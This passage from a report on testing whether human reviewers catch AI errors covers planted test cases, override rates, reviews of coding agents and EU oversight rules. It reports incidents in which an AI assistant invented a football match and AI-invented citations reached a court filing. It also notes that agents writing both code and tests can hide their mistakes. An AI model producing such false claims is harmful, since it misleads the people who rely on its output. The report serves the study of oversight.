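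Reliability also depends on how much people differ. If the hospital's clinicians were all equally careful, the reliability of their scores would be near zero no matter how many letters they read. Each score could still be a good estimate of that person's catch rate. A clinician who catches 80 of 100 test errors has a true catch rate of roughly 72% to 88%, and that range doesn't depend on her colleagues' scores.

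The hospital can judge its overall arrangement much sooner than it can judge one clinician. At the airport's rate, the eight clinicians would together see about 30 test errors a week, so in two weeks the hospital would have the 59 it needs to test a claimed catch rate of 95%. Even a first indication of one clinician's catch rate would take half a year, so the hospital has good reason to use the early results to change the screen and the workload rather than to rank staff.

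### Covert tests with real items

Screeners' high scores on fictional weapons are useful only if the same screeners also find real ones. The airport regularly ran *covert tests*, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 covert tests (1,194 elsewhere in the paper) with the screeners' TIP scores.

Screeners found the item in 79% of covert tests. A TIP score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item, which would be the difference between a 79% chance and about an 85% chance. The analysis controlled for the type of item, the difficulty of the test, the checkpoint and the machine.

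The result supports using TIP to compare screeners, but not to estimate how many real weapons they find. Hit rates were higher on TIP than in the covert tests, so a screener who catches 90% of fictional items will probably catch a smaller share of real ones. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation between the two measures in one set of data and none in another. The later study averaged each screener's TIP results from the six months before and after each covert test, so it shows that the two measures are correlated but doesn't establish that TIP scores predict future performance.

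A larger gap is that the airport had no usable record of false alarms. Its system counted the bags that screeners rejected, but many of those contained forbidden liquids or laptops that passengers had failed to take out. Without a false alarm rate, nobody can calculate d′, so a high TIP score may only show that a screener rejects bags readily.

Buser and colleagues also argue that TIP cannot replace covert tests. TIP tests only the reading of X-ray images, while a covert test can also include the hand search. With TIP, a screener who presses the button and sees that no fictional item is present may also wrongly conclude that the bag is safe.

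### Unrealistic test images

Some fictional items are easy to spot because they look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 TIP images and judged that 34% had a technical flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay at an odd angle among neatly packed items. In interviews, screeners also described weapons in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

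The screeners found fault with 65% of the images where the software had put the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those where it had put the weapon in a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that TIP still serves its purpose, since two-thirds of the images looked realistic, but they warn that screeners might start looking for the flaws instead of the weapons.

### Why people miss rare targets

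Injected cases may also change how well people work, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Two common explanations are that people give up the search sooner when they rarely find anything, and that they demand more evidence before they report a target.

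*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose sharply (an effect size of 1.8), but their ability to tell targets from other items (d′) did not change significantly. At the d′ of 1.53 in the earlier example, a higher threshold alone could reduce the share of wrong labels that clinicians catch from 60% to 30%.

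The true shift may be smaller than the pooled figure. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when researchers leave weak results unpublished, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data. Most of the experiments put targets in 2% to 5% of cases, a range that includes the hospital's 4% error rate, but all of them involved searching images.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in experiments where people were told after every trial whether they were right. Nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was no target, so people probably learn from it how rare targets are. The hospital could give feedback only on its test letters.

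### Do test cases help people find real errors?

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested feedback of this limited kind in four experiments with students. In the first, 102 participants looked for a letter T among L-like shapes. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials, which gave no feedback. In one part of the experiment, the researchers added 50 *probe trials* with feedback. For some participants, the probe trials were scattered among the ordinary ones and always contained a T, while for others they came in one block and half contained a T. Both arrangements significantly increased the share of real targets participants found, and false alarms stayed rare.

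The second experiment tested whether the gain extends to targets unlike the probes. Its 160 participants looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the probes contained each letter. The more often a letter appeared in the probes, the more its detection improved. When all the probes contained one letter, detection of the other did not improve.

Eye tracking in the third experiment suggested why. Participants looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the probes, so they were less likely to overlook that letter entirely. Overall, they found 75.6% of the real targets with probes and 68.0% without.

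In the fourth experiment, only half of the 81 participants received feedback on the probes. In the two groups combined, detection of the commonly probed letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and the gain did not depend significantly on feedback. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because participants who received it were more accurate overall. But that comparison includes the trials without probes, in which nobody received feedback, so the two groups may have differed in ability.

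The second experiment matters most for the hospital because, if every test letter is about newly swollen joints, clinicians may get better at noticing those but not at noticing an alarming blood test. The hospital therefore has to vary the evidence of urgency in its test letters, and it should not expect the programme to help with an error nobody thought to include.

The rate of probes was also much higher than a hospital could use. In the first experiment, the scattered probes raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. Thirty wrongly labelled test letters a week would raise the hospital's share of wrong labels only from 4% to about 7%. Becker and colleagues mention research in which airports that adopted TIP improved their threat detection more than others did, but most performance data from US airports are secret. The hospital should run the programme for the measurements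 and treat any improvement in detection as a bonus.

Exaggerating how many errors people miss is not a good substitute for injecting test cases. Kunar and colleagues asked untrained participants to find cancers in mammograms, and falsely told some of them that they were missing about 40% of the cancers when most people missed 20%. These participants missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but they raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without (d′) did not differ significantly. When the researchers gave false feedback about both kinds of mistake, false alarms rose and misses did not fall.

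### Testing the software without the person

A hospital can test its software controls separately. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) reports ten years of results from a test of prescribing software in 2,314 US hospitals. The Leapfrog Group, a patient safety organisation, runs the test. A hospital enters invented patients into its live record system. A clinician then prescribes drugs that would harm them and records whether the software gives a warning or blocks the order. Most of these orders come from real cases in which patients were injured or died.

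The test also includes harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many warnings about them, so a hospital cannot get a good score by claiming a warning for everything.

The average hospital's software caught 53.9% of the dangerous orders in 2009 and 65.6% in 2018. In 2018, simpler checks, such as those for allergies, scored 85.6%, while checks that need more information about the patient scored 46.1%. The national averages were probably lower, because hospitals volunteered for the test and Classen and colleagues kept the better score when a hospital took it twice in a year.

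In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) compared Medi-Span, a database of drug risks, as its maker supplies it with the same product in use in hospitals. With every warning switched on, Medi-Span scored 94%. Hospitals that used it averaged 65.7% in 2018, and individual scores ranged from 24.2% to 100%.

| Type of warning | Product with every warning on | Average hospital, 2018 |
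|---|---|---|
| Drug unsuitable for an older patient | 100% | 22% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Two drugs that interact | 100% | 78% |
| Drug the patient is allergic to | 100% | 96.6% |

Hospitals choose which warnings to show, and many switch some off because doctors tire of them. Other warnings are on, but the software lacks the information to trigger them. For example, it can warn about drugs that harm a fetus, but most hospitals struggle to keep an accurate record of who is pregnant. A hospital could truthfully report on a checklist that its software has pregnancy warnings even if they never appear.

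Some of the paper's authors work for the maker of Medi-Span, and the 94% comes from a single version of the test, which they ran outside any hospital's record system. A hospital that switched on every warning would interrupt its doctors constantly, so 94% is not a realistic target. But scores still vary widely between hospitals, and that finding does not depend on the 94% figure. In 2024, scores in one group of 16 hospitals ranged from 26% to 89%, although all 16 used the same record system and drug database.

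The test records whether a warning appears, but not whether the doctor heeds it. If software scored 66% and doctors heeded 60% of its warnings, they would avoid about 40% of the dangerous orders. The referral hospital can test its software the same way, by repeating its checks of the separate rule and the page count every month and after every update. But to learn what clinicians do with a wrong label, it has to give them test letters.

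### An injection programme for the referral tool

The programme below applies these findings to the invented hospital, and its numbers are only a starting point. Each week, the hospital adds 60 test letters to the 1,000 real ones.

| Test letters a week | Label on screen | Right label | What the hospital measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | "Routine", with the decisive fact in the summary | "Urgent" | Catch rate when the evidence is easy to see |
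| 10 | "Routine", with the decisive fact only in the full letter | "Urgent" | Catch rate when the summary is incomplete |
| 10 | "Urgent" | "Routine" | Catch rate for unnecessary early appointments |
| 15 | "Urgent" | "Urgent" | False rejections that would delay an urgent patient |
| 15 | "Routine" | "Routine" | False rejections that would waste an early appointment |

Half of the test letters have the right label so that the hospital can measure the false rejection rate, which the airport lacked. This also means that clinicians gain nothing by recognising a test. If every test letter had a wrong label, a clinician who noticed anything odd about a letter could reject the label without reading further.

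In six weeks, the hospital would have about 60 test letters for each type of wrong label. The false rejection rates would take longer to estimate. If clinicians reject 10% of correct "urgent" labels, 20 weeks of testing would narrow the estimate to between roughly 7% and 13%.

**Making the letters believable.** As in the planted-error test, the hospital can use old letters about patients with a known diagnosis, but it has to change the names, dates and anything else that could identify those patients. Each test patient needs a plausible medical record, because a clinician who looks for the record and finds nothing will know the letter is a test. Before using the letters, the hospital can mix them with real ones and ask a few clinicians from outside the programme to pick out the fakes. If they do clearly better than chance, they can explain how they recognised the fakes.

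Test letters can't be reused as often as X-ray images, because a clinician may remember a whole letter after one reading. An airport can insert the same image of a gun into scans of a thousand different bags. With 30 wrongly labelled letters a week, each of the eight clinicians sees about four, so a library of 200 would last roughly a year before anyone saw a repeat. The hospital would need another 200 with correct labels, and it should retire letters that clinicians have discussed among themselves.

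**Removing them before anyone acts.** A fictional gun disappears from the screen at the press of a button, but a fictional patient could take a real appointment. The hospital can handle each test letter as follows:

1. A coordinator adds the letter to the queue under a patient number from a block that the hospital never gives to real patients.
2. The clinician confirms or changes the label.
3. The screen immediately shows that the letter was a test, which label was right, and which sentence in the letter settles the matter.
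4. The referral software deletes the decision instead of passing it to the booking system.
5. The booking system separately refuses every number in the test block, in case the deletion fails.
6. At the end of the day, the coordinator checks every deleted letter against the list of tests.

The last step guards against the programme's worst failure, in which the software mistakes a real letter for a test and deletes it. That patient would have no appointment, and nobody would be looking for the letter. A clinician might call the GP about a test letter before making a decision, so the telephone number on it should lead to the coordinator. The hospital must also keep test letters out of its waiting-time statistics and any data the supplier uses to train the tool.

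The hospital should never put a wrong label on a real patient's letter, because a clinician who missed the error would delay that patient's care. Test letters also take time. At two minutes each, 60 a week add up to two hours of clinicians' work. On the Monday after the holiday, a clinician with 180 real letters would receive about 11 tests as well. Suspending the tests that day would leave the hospital with no data on the conditions it most needs to measure. Instead, a colleague can take 11 of her real letters, so that she still reads 180 in the hour and no patient waits longer.

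If clinicians miss most of the test letters whose summaries are incomplete, they have probably missed real ones too, and the hospital should have specialists reread recent "routine" letters of the same kind.

**Telling the staff.** Clinicians should know that the programme exists, roughly how many letters are tests and what the hospital does with the results, but not which letters are tests. They should also know that if no message appears after they confirm a label, the letter was real but the label may still be wrong. A busy clinician could easily assume that the label was right. The hospital should promise in writing not to use individual scores for discipline, at least until the scores are reliable enough for that purpose. For most clinicians that would take about a year, by which time the hospital may have changed the screen and made the earlier scores obsolete.

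**Checking the whole chain.** The hospital can also borrow the covert test. A few times a month, a cooperating GP sends an invented letter by the normal route, through the scanner, the tool, the clinician and the booking system. The coordinator lifts the block on test numbers for these letters and cancels the appointment the same day. There would be too few of them to calculate the clinicians' catch rate, particularly since the tool will label many of them correctly. But they could expose faults in steps that the injected letters skip, such as the scanner dropping a page.

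### What carries over from baggage screening

The hospital can use the same basic method, including the reliability formula, believable cases and the check against a more realistic test, but it may need a different number of test cases. The figure of 100 depends on how much the screeners at one airport differed from each other and on how hard their images were, so the hospital has to estimate the reliability of its own scores by splitting them into halves, as Buser and colleagues did.

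The airport screeners also searched each image without a recommendation, because their machines had no automatic detection of explosives, whereas the clinician starts from a label that is usually right. TIP therefore provides evidence about how well people find rare things, but not about how well they overrule a machine. Automation bias could make the clinician's catch rate lower than a screener's.

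A screener who is unsure can reject the bag, and a colleague will settle the question within minutes. The referral screen offers only "urgent" and "routine", so a clinician who is unsure has to guess or spend more of her 20 seconds. A third button that sends the letter to a rheumatologist would make her task more like the screener's. The hospital would then have to decide whether pressing it counts as catching an error.

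Finally, urgency is a matter of judgement in a way that the presence of a gun in a bag is not, so some clinicians who "miss" a test letter will have a good argument for the label they chose. The hospital should let them challenge the official answer, and remove the letter from the library and from past scores if the specialists no longer agree on the answer.

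## Records and incidents from deployed systems

A hospital that injects test letters knows which labels are wrong because it chose them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault created a similar test by accident by showing wrong risk scores to staff who were making decisions about real children.

### Wrong risk scores in child welfare

Staff at the county's child welfare hotline decide whether to investigate each report of suspected abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that predicts how likely a child is to be removed from home or reported again, and shows the result as a score from 1 to 20. If the removal score for any child in the case is 18 or more, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". Staff can still decline to investigate, but they need a supervisor's approval.

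The county later discovered that some of the tool's database queries had wrongly returned zeros, which distorted the scores. Using data on 11,802 referrals, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the score each family should have had and compared it with the score shown on the screen. Most of the scores shown were right or nearly right.

| On the screen | Cases | Share that staff sent for investigation |
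|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Score too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Score right or too high | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" | All | 66% |
| "Mandatory" | Label shown in error | 57% |

Staff investigated underestimated cases about twice as often as other cases with similar displayed scores. If they had followed the screen, they would have investigated equal shares of both groups. The investigations suggest that staff were right to depart from it. Among the investigated cases with scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

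Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They rejected 43% of the "mandatory" labels shown in error, but they also rejected 34% of all "mandatory" labels, most of which were probably correct. The approval rule may partly explain this, since staff needed a supervisor's approval to overrule a "mandatory" label but not to investigate a low-scoring case. The referral hospital has a similar imbalance if clinicians must file a report whenever they change a label.

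The hotline staff had advantages over the clinician with 180 letters. They had heard the call, could open county records that still held the correct family history, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool gave them a score with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing the data behind the score might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged staff from opening the records, much as the two-line summary discourages the clinician from opening the letter. The study is therefore good evidence for giving reviewers independent information and the time to use it, but much weaker evidence for human review in general.

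A "wrong" score here means one that differs from the recalculated score, which is itself only a prediction. Staff who ignored the tool completely would also have seemed to correct its errors. The county's staff did not ignore it, since they investigated 71% of the cases that met the "mandatory" threshold on the recalculated score, up from 58% before the tool arrived. But the data cannot show how often they noticed that a score looked wrong and how often they just acted on what the caller had told them. Although the child got the right decision either way, the difference matters to the county because staff can correct many individual cases without anyone realising that the tool is broken.

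The errors people catch differ between settings. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of courts in Maryland, where human mistakes had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high but were more likely to follow those that were mistakenly low for violent offences.

### What an override rate can and cannot show

Few organisations can recalculate every recommendation after the fact. Many can easily count their *override rate*, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, because it needs only the log. But the rate combines good corrections with bad ones:

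override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false rejection rate

Suppose that three hospitals each process 1,000 letters, and that clinicians in each change 20 labels, an override rate of 2%.

| Hospital | Wrong labels | Wrong labels changed | Right labels changed | Wrong labels let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool, careful clinicians | 20 | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| Less accurate tool, hurried clinicians | 40 | 8 | 12 | 32 |
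| Poor tool, clinicians who change labels at random | 100 | 2 | 18 | 98 |

The first hospital has excellent review and the third has none, but managers at both see the same figure. A high rate is just as ambiguous, since it could mean the tool is poor or that reviewers distrust a good one.

In Allegheny County, staff overrode 34% of "mandatory" labels. Without the recalculated scores, nobody could have judged whether that was too many or too few. Staff may have made some of these decisions for reasons unrelated to the score, since they also consider whether the county has investigated the family recently and whether anyone is free to visit. The county investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it investigates as many as it has the capacity for.

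Reviewers may also override recommendations more often for one group than for another, and an average would not show this. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones.

Trends are also hard to interpret, because the rate falls both when the tool improves and when clinicians stop checking its recommendations. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. It also argues that long use of automation weakens the skills a reviewer needs to spot a mistake. It is a position paper that draws on other people's research, and it does not measure how quickly either effect develops. De-Arteaga and colleagues also leave open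 whether hotline staff who had never worked without the score would have done as well.

The override rate is more useful when the hospital has a separate estimate of how often the tool is wrong. If the tool mislabels 4% of letters and clinicians change only 2% of labels, they catch at most half of the errors.

The hospital can get such an estimate by asking a specialist to reread a random sample of the letters whose labels clinicians confirmed. In the earlier example, clinicians correct 24 wrong labels a week and confirm 880 labels, of which 16 are wrong. A specialist who reread 100 confirmed letters a week would find about 18 missed errors in ten weeks. If the hospital also checked the labels that clinicians changed, it could estimate the catch rate to be between 50% and 70%. Injected test letters would give a more precise estimate in the same time, but rereading covers the errors the tool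 actually makes, including kinds that nobody thought to test for.

### Looking for copied text in doctors' notes

Researchers can also look for an AI system's influence in what its users write, as Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients described their symptoms to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, with or without help from staff. The chatbot wrote a report with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists read the report for an average of 15 seconds, and their consultations with patients who had used the chatbot on their own were 28.7% shorter than those with patients who had not used it.

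To find out whether the specialists were copying the chatbot, the researchers trained software to distinguish 576 notes about patients who had used it from 300 about patients who had not. The software scored 0.57 on F1, which combines the share of chatbot users' notes it found with the share of its identifications that were correct. Guessing by coin toss would score about the same on this mix of notes. The two groups of notes also showed no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that the doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

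However, the researchers showed each report on the patient's phone so that doctors could not paste it into their notes. The result is consistent with this design control having worked, but the trial had no comparison group in which doctors could copy the report.

The result is weak evidence about whether the doctors would have caught a wrong diagnosis. The software may not detect when a doctor accepts the chatbot's diagnosis and types it in her own words, and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial did not measure a catch rate. When experts compared a sample of the reports with the doctors' notes, the diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases. Across history, diagnosis and tests, the two disagreed in 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, and in the remainder the doctor had written nothing to compare. Like a low override rate, this low rate of disagreement could mean that the chatbot was right or that the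 doctors trusted it too much.

The referral hospital has no equivalent of the patient's phone. A clinician who clicks "confirm" copies the tool's label into the booking system without typing anything.

### How developers review the work of software agents

Interviews can show what people do when they say they have reviewed something. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. All used agents that plan and write code with some independence, and 12 worked at the same technology company as the researchers.

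Developers did much of their oversight before the agent started work. They wrote standing instructions, listed files the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it and split large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched it work. When they discussed oversight, they mostly talked about reviewing the finished code, which they found hard because they had not written it and there was so much of it. Each time they asked the agent to fix something, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed other parts of the code.

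To save time, they used four shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasoning or its summary of changes for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". A log would record this as a thorough human review, but he admitted that he could not judge Go code. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, he had the code in front of him but lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong with it.

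Some of the shortcuts are riskier than others. Tests can be a strong control if somebody other than the agent decides what the code should do, which is why one developer argued that people must take full responsibility for the tests. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but their agreement helps only if they tend to make different mistakes.

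Some developers reviewed the agent's code more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations. This is a sensible use of limited time as long as nobody later deploys the demonstration.

Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Their interviews cannot show how many errors each shortcut lets through, and developers may overstate how careful they are. The participants worked at well-resourced companies and mostly gave their agents small tasks, so the study may understate how hard it is to review longer tasks.

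### What organisations changed after failures

*When AI Fails, What Works* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) examines what happened after AI failures became public. The researchers collected 9,705 news articles from three AI incident databases and used a language model to extract any responses to the failures. About 71% of the articles mentioned at least one response. The model then sorted the responses into categories, and the researchers checked 300 of its classifications by hand.

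They started from Saeri and colleagues' catalogue of measures, but about 40% of the labels they assigned did not fit it, so they added new categories. Some covered organisations that withdrew a feature or an entire system, stopped using it in certain places, paid compensation, or lost access to a market. Others covered intervention by courts and regulators, investigations into the cause, and training or support for the people affected. The last was denial, in which an organisation rejected responsibility and changed nothing.

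 Air Canada, for example, suspended its customer chatbot after a dispute over a refund that cost the airline only US$482.

The analysis records what organisations did but, despite the paper's title, has no data on whether the measures worked. It also depends on what journalists chose to report. They cover lawsuits and withdrawn products, but probably not a hospital that replaces a misleading summary with the full letter. The controls that matter most for human review may therefore be largely missing from the articles.

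### The football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. On 16 October, the city council's safety advisory group had advised Aston Villa to give the visiting fans no tickets, the option West Midlands Police preferred. After public criticism, the group's chair asked the police for a written report on the evidence, which had to be "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it".

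*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives the preliminary findings of the chief inspector of constabulary, who reviewed about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews.

The police report, dated 24 October, stated that Maccabi Tel Aviv's last match in the UK was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. No such match took place. An interviewee told the inspectors that the claim was "an AI hallucination" from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

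The force has an intelligence structure for validating such material, but some of the report's contents never went through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The most senior level of the force apparently approved the report, so the false match passed a second human check.

Anyone could have disproved the claim in minutes with a list of past fixtures. The force could have required a primary source for every factual statement and had someone other than the author open each source before releasing the report. A rule that all material must pass through the intelligence unit would have helped only if the unit also required the sources and opened them.

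The report leaked, and in November *The Sunday Times* questioned its account of disorder at an earlier Maccabi Tel Aviv match in Amsterdam. The inspection, which the Home Secretary had commissioned, then linked the false match to Copilot. Even then, the chief constable told the inspectors and a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI. According to The National (2026), he later apologised to the committee, explaining that he had thought the error came from a Google search. If the report had recorded the source of each claim, he could have checked where the error came from.

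The police briefings before the 16 October decision did not include the false match, so accounts that treat it as a main reason for the ban overstate its role. However, Cooke suggests that the report's inaccuracies would already have been in the commanders' minds, and the advisory group planned to use the report to reconsider the matter.

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and traces only one to AI. One of the others was the claim that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. Dutch police said that one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal. Cooke concludes that confirmation bias influenced the force's assessment. A control that applied only to AI output would have missed the other seven, but checking every claim against its source could have caught all eight.

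Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, argue that general-purpose AI undermines human review because its open-ended text has no agreed standard of correctness. The false match was a simpler problem because it was a single claim that was either true or false. They also observe that public servants often adopt these tools without a formal rollout, which may be more relevant here. An organisation that reviews only the AI systems it has officially introduced will not ask what happens when an employee pastes an AI search result into a report. The referral hospital needs a scenario in which a clinician gives a difficult letter to a general chatbot.

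### Invented citations in a legal brief

Popchanovska and colleagues describe several lawyers who filed documents containing court cases that AI had invented. In a case reported in 2025, a law firm in California had to pay US$31,000 after it submitted a brief with fabricated citations.

The firm's own review before filing should have caught the error. Nobody could find two of the cited authorities in any legal database, so a search at that stage would have exposed them. The paper's brief account leaves unclear who at the firm read the document and how carefully.

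Software could provide most of the missing control by looking up every citation and blocking the filing if any had no match. This would work even if the lawyer approved everything. It would not catch a brief that misdescribed a real case, so somebody would still have to read the cases. Litigation also provides a later check that the police report lacked, because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up each other's citations.

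Both incidents involved claims that an outsider could disprove with a simple search. The wrong "routine" label is harder to detect because no database lists the correct urgency of each letter, and the patient may never learn that she should have had an earlier appointment.

### Errors that never reach the record

An AI error normally enters an incident database only if it gets past the reviewer, somebody later discovers it and a journalist writes about it. If an officer had looked up the West Ham match and deleted the sentence, there would have been no incident. Incident records therefore contain many failures of human review and almost none of its successes, so they cannot show how often review works.

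Two hospitals can have the same incident count even if one processes far more letters and reviews them far better. Suppose each uses a tool that mislabels 4% of letters. One hospital processes 10,000 letters a week and its clinicians catch 95% of the wrong labels, while the other processes 1,000 and its clinicians catch 50%. Each lets 20 errors through a week. The counts would also depend on how hard each hospital looked for errors, and a hospital that never rereads letters labelled "routine" might report no incidents.

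The Allegheny County study has its own selection problem, which may make human review look better than it is. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that faults like the one in the county's system are common and that organisations rarely disclose them. The county let researchers examine its fault, and they found that staff had corrected many of the wrong scores. Organisations whose staff followed wrong scores without question have less reason to publish the data.

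Incidents are still a good source of failure scenarios, because each one shows how a real error got past people. The hospital can add to them by recording its near misses, such as a wrong "routine" label that a clinician changed after opening the full letter. If the record included what made her open it, the design team would know which part of the screen to keep.

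## What regulators ask organisations to show

The hospital could now give a regulator its clinicians' catch rate, their false rejection rate and a list of near misses, but most official texts on human oversight would require much less. A regulator can ask for proof that oversight exists, such as a job description and a working "change" button, or proof that it works, such as the share of wrong labels that clinicians correct. Rules in the EU, the UK and the US mainly require the first kind, although some recent guidance describes how to collect the second.

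### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Article 14, which Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reprint in full, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable those people to:

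- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

These points cover two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, access to information and power to change the result, but do not mention time, workload or incentives. If the invented hospital were in the EU and its tool were high-risk, the supplier could have something to show for every point by providing a manual, a warning about automation bias and working buttons, while the clinician still had only 20 seconds for each letter. On automation bias, the article requires only awareness, yet in Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the students with the most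 accurate idea of how often the AI was wrong caught the fewest errors.

The article could be read more strictly, because it requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" and gives the purpose of oversight as preventing or minimising risks. A supplier would struggle to argue that a confirmation screen serves this purpose if most reviewers miss most errors. But the article contains no measure of effectiveness, and Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant". They are especially worried about audits that accept a justification written after the event.

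The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes recognising people from a distance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second reviewer who relies on the first adds less. The rule sets the number of reviewers but not how many false matches they must catch. It also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match in these areas could lead to somebody's arrest.

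### Later dates and unfinished standards

Many of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, now apply from 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, are delayed by 12 months, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. If the hospital's tool counted as a high-risk medical device, the duties would therefore apply to it from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

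The European Union gave delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the change. Suppliers need these standards to turn a phrase like "effectively overseen" into something they can build and an auditor can check. By the summer, the European standards bodies had made progress on some subjects but not on oversight. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* records that they adopted the quality management standard on 12 July. CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft.

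The standard on human oversight is also a draft. The standards bodies first planned to cover oversight together with logging and transparency, but have since given it its own part. Germany's standards body, DIN, published the draft on 7 August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and invited comments until 7 October. Its contents list goes further than the Act in ways that suit a scenario-based review, with clauses on identifying risk scenarios, on the time available to react and on overload. It lists "testing for automation bias" separately from "awareness of automation bias", whereas Article 14 mentions only awareness. For biometric identification, the draft has clauses on keeping reviewers independent and on technical measures to block unreviewed matches.

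How much the standard will demand depends on its final wording. A test for automation bias could be a questionnaire or a set of planted errors with a pass mark. The standard is primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so a supplier might test its screen with rested volunteers, and the hospital would have to find out for itself what happens during a backlog.

An international standard at a similar stage, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), went to a 12-week ballot as a draft on 24 November 2025. It is meant to apply to every type of organisation and throughout a system's life, but it offers guidance rather than requirements.

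Some national authorities have published their own advice in the meantime. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, uses a failure scenario to show why oversight is needed, in this case by a doctor. A faulty device misreads a patient's blood, an AI system proposes the wrong dose of insulin, no doctor checks it, and the patient injects it. A design review would also ask whether a doctor checking the dose could have noticed the faulty reading. The agency's non-binding guide also includes a measure headed "Awareness. Forced error", a name that suggests planted errors.

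### Data protection regulators and reviewer tests

The EDPS, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, comes closest to asking for proof that oversight works. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, is a self-assessment for those institutions. Many of its items concern whether something exists, such as a documented set of responsibilities or an override button that is easy to reach. Others would produce evidence about how well people perform:

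- Training includes exercises based on scenarios and known failures.
- The organisation sets indicators for oversight, such as the error detection rate (the catch rate) and the frequency of overrides.
- It periodically tests how operators decide without the system.
- It regularly injects "red team" anomalies and records how accurately and quickly operators respond.
- Auditors examine a sample of the decision log, for example 10%, that includes different outcomes.

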